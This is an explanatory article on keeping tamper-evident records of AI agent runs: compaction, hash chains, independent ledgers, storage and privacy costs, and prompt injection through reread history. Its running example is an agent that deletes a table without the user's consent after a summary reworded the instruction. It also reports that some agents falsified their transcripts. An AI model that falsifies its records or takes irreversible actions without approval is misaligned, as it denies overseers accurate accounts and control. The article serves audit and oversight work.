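If two future steps need different treatment, the fuller treatment applies, and a field stays exact if its use is unclear. All the originals remain in storage. On 147 tasks from PinchBench, a benchmark of office-style work, the agent scored 87.6, compared with 72.6 without compression and 81.4 with periodic summaries. It also read about a quarter fewer tokens than without compression.

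This method would protect the user's sentence about the old table only if the software treats a prohibition as something the agent still has to respect. It did in the cooking example, where the user wanted certain browser tabs left open. But Zhuang and colleagues accept that their analysis covers only the needs it can identify from the run so far. No copying step in the migration depends on a rule about deletion, so the analysis might miss it.

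| System | Can the agent reread the originals? | What the stored history may lack |
|---|---|---|
| StateComp | No | Nothing by design |
| LCM | Yes, through a subagent | The contents of large files |
| Scroll | Yes, by writing a program | Nothing by design |
| Field-by-field method | Yes, where it left a pointer | Nothing by design |
| Cloudflare's toolkit | Yes, if the developer adds a search tool | Parts of oversized tool outputs |

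The evidence on whether rereading helps is mixed. Lin and colleagues tested agents in an environment whose description was 256,000 tokens long. An agent that worked from summaries solved 65.3% of the tasks, and one that could recall the removed history solved 66.7%. Scroll solved 86.7%, but an agent with no special memory that handled tool results in code solved 85.3%, so most of the gain seems to come from that approach. In Zhuang and colleagues' tests, LCM did slightly worse than periodic summaries on PinchBench (78.8 against 81.4) and slightly better on long web tasks, fully completing 9% of them against 5%.

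The results are very different when the task is to answer questions about the past. On a benchmark with conversations of 10 million tokens, Scroll scored 73.1. When Lin and colleagues replaced the originals with summaries, the score fell to 19.9, and it was near zero on questions that needed exact values. An investigator's questions are mostly of this kind.

### Keeping a record for people and giving it back to the agent

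Keeping a record for people is a separate decision from letting the agent read it, but developers easily confuse the two because both involve saving the same text. Saving the full history to a file did not raise benchmark scores, so a developer who judges a log by the agent's scores may delete it.

The agent needs its history only while it works, but people may need the record months later. A harness could therefore give the agent a searchable copy that expires when the task ends and put another copy in long-term storage. The two copies need not have the same contents. For example, the agent might have to reuse an access key that should not be kept in a six-month archive, while the archive should keep a malicious web page that the agent shouldn't read again.

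The agent also doesn't need the whole log at once. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026) keeps the full history but lets a coding agent request a window of it, such as the last 20 events or those around a given event. The agent doesn't need to be able to change the log either. In Scroll, programs that the model writes can read the log but not alter it.

### Putting the log out of the agent's reach

An ordinary session file doesn't meet that last condition, and some of the OpenAI agents that METR investigated did falsify parts of their transcripts. The recorder should at least run under a separate account and allow new entries but no changes to existing ones. A separate machine is safer, because an agent that gains administrator rights on its own machine could override those restrictions.

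Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, analysed this problem long before AI agents. A machine with a constant, reliable connection to a trusted one can send each log entry there as soon as it creates it, and an attacker who later takes over the first machine can't change or delete the stored copy. Their cryptographic method is for machines without such a connection. An agent that uses a hosted model is online at every step, so most companies can use the simpler solution.

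However, the company also controls the trusted machine. Suppose it did the migration as a contractor for a client, and the two disagree about who authorised the deletion. The client has no reason to trust a log that the contractor could have edited.

### A hash chain, worked on three entries

A hash function turns text of any length into a short number called a hash. In a widely used one, SHA-256, the hash is 32 bytes long, and nobody knows how to find two texts that share one. A hash chain calculates each entry's hash from its own text and the hash before it:

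h_i = H(h_{i−1}, e_i)

Here e_i is the text of entry i, h_i is its hash, and the chain starts from h_0 = 0.

A toy function illustrates the principle. Let each entry's text correspond to a number e, and let H(h, e) be the remainder when 31h + e is divided by 997. The first entry in the table corresponds to 412, so its hash is 412. The second corresponds to 105, and 31 × 412 + 105 = 12,877, which leaves a remainder of 913. The third corresponds to 871, and 31 × 913 + 871 = 29,174, which leaves a remainder of 261.

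| Entry | Original hash | Hash after someone rewrites entry 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. User: "Do not delete the old table until I confirm" | 412 | 538 |
| 2. Summary 2: "Drop the old table once row counts match" | 913 | 831 |
| 3. Command that deletes the table | 261 | 710 |

In the last column, the contractor has changed the first entry to "Delete the old table when you have finished", which corresponds to 538. Entries 2 and 3 are unchanged, but their hashes change because each hash depends on the one before it.

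If the contractor changes the text but not the hashes, anyone who recalculates the chain will notice. But replacing all three hashes as well would make the new chain consistent. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes an evidence log of this kind, acknowledges that the log alone can't stop someone who controls the storage from doing this. The remedy is to give an outside party the latest hash as the run proceeds. If the client has held the hash 261 since the day of the migration, a chain that ends in 710 can't be the original.

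The lodged hash proves that nobody has since changed, removed or reordered the entries up to that point. Entries written after the last lodged hash have no such protection, so the contractor should lodge hashes often. As Schneier and Kelsey point out, cryptography can reveal that someone deleted entries but can't prevent the deletion.

The outside party can be ordinary. In the migration, the contractor could email the hash to the client every hour. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a system that stores its hashes on a public blockchain, and it detected every edit, deletion and reordering in their tests. But they consider storage that nobody can overwrite sufficient for a company's internal audits. The blockchain is worthwhile when the parties to a dispute never agreed on someone they both trust.

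### What the chain can't prove

A hash chain protects whatever the recorder wrote, including false statements by the model. If the recorder never wrote down the deletion command, the chain ends at 913 and every check still passes.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to its record and made the harness falsify the record as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never written. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

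Records can also have gaps when nobody is trying to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Tool calls were missing for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Of the 365 unaltered records that Dai and colleagues checked, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

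Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves more generally that records written only by the party under audit cannot establish that every action followed the rules. If the party had taken one more action, a forbidden one, and not recorded it, the records would be identical. Any method that reads only these records would therefore give the same verdict in both cases, so if it accepts the claim in the first case, it is wrong in the second. Signing or hashing the records does not change this. Disproving the claim takes only one confirmed action and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include it.

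### A second writer

The solution is to have a program other than the harness keep a log. Whatever a harness records, it has to call the model and act on the outside world, and another program can log both. Dai and colleagues had the sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent ran, keep such a log. Software then compared it with the harness's record, counting items found only in the log as omissions and items found only in the record as fabrications.

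In 84 runs with a model the researchers had not used when designing the rules, the method caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean records. The model provider's stored copy of each call matched the ledger byte for byte, so a provider that retains data could also serve as the second writer.

Dai and colleagues audited 16 frameworks. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the framework, and the other three kept only an append-only log that the framework itself wrote.

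The runs lasted at most seven minutes, so they provide little evidence about multi-day work with many compactions. In principle, though, the method suits compaction well, because a request for a summary is a model call like any other, and the ledger would record both the request and the returned text. Encrypted summaries would still be unreadable.

Someone independent of the agent's operator should run the ledger. In the contractor's case, that could be the client, whose database the agent was already changing.

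### What the record costs to store

At about four bytes per token, the migration's figures are as follows.

| What the company stores | Tokens | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Each event once | 1.2 million | 4.8 MB |
| The three summaries | 9,000 | 0.04 MB |
| Every model input in full | 92 million | 370 MB |
| Every model input, if the run had no compaction | 360 million | 1,440 MB |

Storing each event once takes the same space however often the harness compacts. Storing every input takes far more because each new input repeats the ones before it. The inputs for the first 150 steps total 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 150), or about 22.7 million tokens. Each of the next three stretches adds the same amount plus 0.45 million tokens for 150 copies of a 3,000-token summary, which brings the total to 92 million.

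Hashing adds little storage or time. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 512 bytes and about 48 microseconds per event, so with two events per step, the migration would need another 0.6 megabytes and less than a tenth of a second in total.

Even the larger amount is affordable to store. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a company that ran 10,000 such migrations a month and kept each record for six months would pay about $6 a month to store the events, or about $440 a month to store every input. By comparison, reading 92 million tokens costs about $9 per run, even at ten cents per million.

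The stronger reason not to store every input is privacy. If the agent prints a customer's record at step 10, that record appears in every later input until the compaction after step 150. The archive then holds about 140 copies, and an erasure request would apply to all of them.

A harness can get most of the benefit of keeping every input in full while using much less space. It can store the events once and keep only a 32-byte hash of each input it sent. The hashes for 600 steps take up 19 kilobytes. An investigator who rebuilds the input to step 430 can check whether it is exact by comparing its hash with the stored one.

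### When other systems' logs are enough

One argument against keeping an agent's record at all is that companies already have other evidence of what it did. Version control records what changed in the code, the database log records which commands ran, and the mail server records what the agent sent. The agent usually can't alter these logs, and they contain much less private material than a transcript. They also show what happened to the company's systems, whereas much of a transcript is the model's own commentary.

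These logs can be better than a transcript for determining whether an agent broke a rule. Zhao describes a firm whose policy requires a person to approve every email attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's chat window recorded a confirmation for one email, but the server that issues approvals had no record of one. If that server's log is complete, it is enough to prove, without the transcript, that the firm broke its own policy.

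The same arrangement would have helped the migration. If the database had required, for each deletion, an approval that named the table and came from a server the agent couldn't control, the agent could not have deleted the table without the user's consent. For irreversible actions, a check like this is more useful than any record.

But two problems remain. In another of Zhao's examples, the mail server shows four emails and the agent's log shows three. People also use the agent's account, so the server's log can't show whether the agent sent the fourth. The other systems also can't show why the agent took an action, even when they record the action correctly. The database log and the approvals would show the company in the migration that the agent had deleted the table without permission, but not that the second summary had reworded the user's condition.

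Semenov and Dorofeev rely on a similar assumption for the agent itself. When the context is full, their software removes steps that changed something before it removes steps that gathered information, because the agent can see the changes by looking at its environment. It never removes the user's messages. With this method, an agent completed 89 tasks in a single session of 80 million tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy. But a deleted table, unlike an edited file, leaves nothing to look at, and the deletion command would have been among the first steps removed.

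Teams that keep less than a complete record can reasonably start with the other systems' logs and add approvals for dangerous actions. They can expect to learn what happened and whether the policy allowed it, but often not why it happened.

### Old text that the agent rereads

Giving an agent its full history can make it perform worse. The history may include a row count from step 50 that was wrong by step 60, or an instruction that the user later withdrew. It may also include a web page with hidden commands. Even if a summary happened to leave those commands out, a search of the history could bring them back word for word, perhaps without the message that warned against them.

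Stale information is partly a problem of presentation. Scroll's entries are numbered and timed, so a program can retrieve both the old and new values and see which came later. On questions about facts that had changed, Scroll scored 92.5, while three other memory systems scored between 45.0 and 75.0. On questions about contradictory statements, Scroll scored 88.1 and the others scored between 32.5 and 58.8. The systems used different models, so these gaps are only indicative. Scroll also did worse than the best of the others on questions about timing. A search tool that returned matching text without its date would probably do much worse.

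Hostile text is harder to deal with. Memory benchmarks measure whether the agent finds the right entry, not whether the entry is safe to read. The harness can label each retrieved passage with its source and present it as quoted material, but models sometimes ignore such labels. A developer worried about this can, as StateComp does, return none of the record to the agent.

Human investigators can use the hostile text as evidence. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder logs the sources an agent consumed before each action, with a hash of each one, so that an investigator can trace a harmful command to the document that prompted it. If investigators use AI agents to read the log, the hidden commands could influence those agents too.

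### Pointers after the log is gone

A summary that refers to "steps 1–150" looks well documented even if the company deleted those steps a month ago. A pointer can also fail less obviously, when the file it leads to changes. LCM stores every message in full, but for a file too large for the context it stores only a summary and the file's location. If the agent later edits the file, the pointer leads to the new version and the record of what the agent originally read is lost. Storing a hash of the file would at least show that it had changed.

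Storing hashes elsewhere doesn't solve this problem. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that an outside commitment shows that a record existed, but keeping the text available needs a separate arrangement.

However, deletion can leave part of the record intact. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' permissions. The system erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps the entries themselves and logs the erasure. Each hash in the chain covers the decision and a hash of the contents, not the contents themselves, so the chain can still be verified. For the migration, such a log would show after a year that the agent ran a command at step 430 and that the contents expired on schedule. If the user had kept a copy of the original instruction, the logged hash would confirm that the copy was genuine.

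These leftover hashes carry a small privacy risk. If someone suspects that an erased entry contained one of a million customer numbers, they can hash all of them in seconds and look for a match. The recorder can prevent this by mixing a random value into each text before hashing it, then erasing that value when it erases the text.

The simplest way to protect an instruction is to copy the user's exact words into each summary. The agent then has the condition in its context, and the summary remains informative if the pointer fails.

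### Records that nobody opens

The intrusion recorded in Anthropic's transcripts went unnoticed for months, so a sceptic could fairly ask why a company should accept the privacy risk of storing records that nobody will read.

Most records will go unread, but they can still be decisive when something goes wrong. When Dai and colleagues gave three models only the final code from a run, the models identified the fault in at most 17% of cases. With the record, they identified it in 74% to 91% of cases.

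Reading is much less reliable for checking whether the record itself is accurate. One model detected 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the clean ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, detected 37%. Giving the models the independent ledger as well hardly changed how often they found the fault. Software that compared the record with the same ledger line by line caught nearly every alteration.

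Better structure also makes records easier to use. Bindschaedler and colleagues store each action with separate fields for the proposed command, the rules that applied, any human approval and the result. They tested two questions on simulated incidents. Every result was relevant when they queried these fields, compared with 1.3% of results for one question and 7.7% for the other when they searched the same events as plain text. The test favoured structured records because the questions matched the fields, but investigators ask about approvals often enough to justify a separate field for them.

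With those fields, a short program could check the log at the end of each job, list every command that deleted data and flag any without a matching confirmation from the user. In the migration, it would have flagged step 430 on the day the agent ran it, while the session file and the old database's log still existed.
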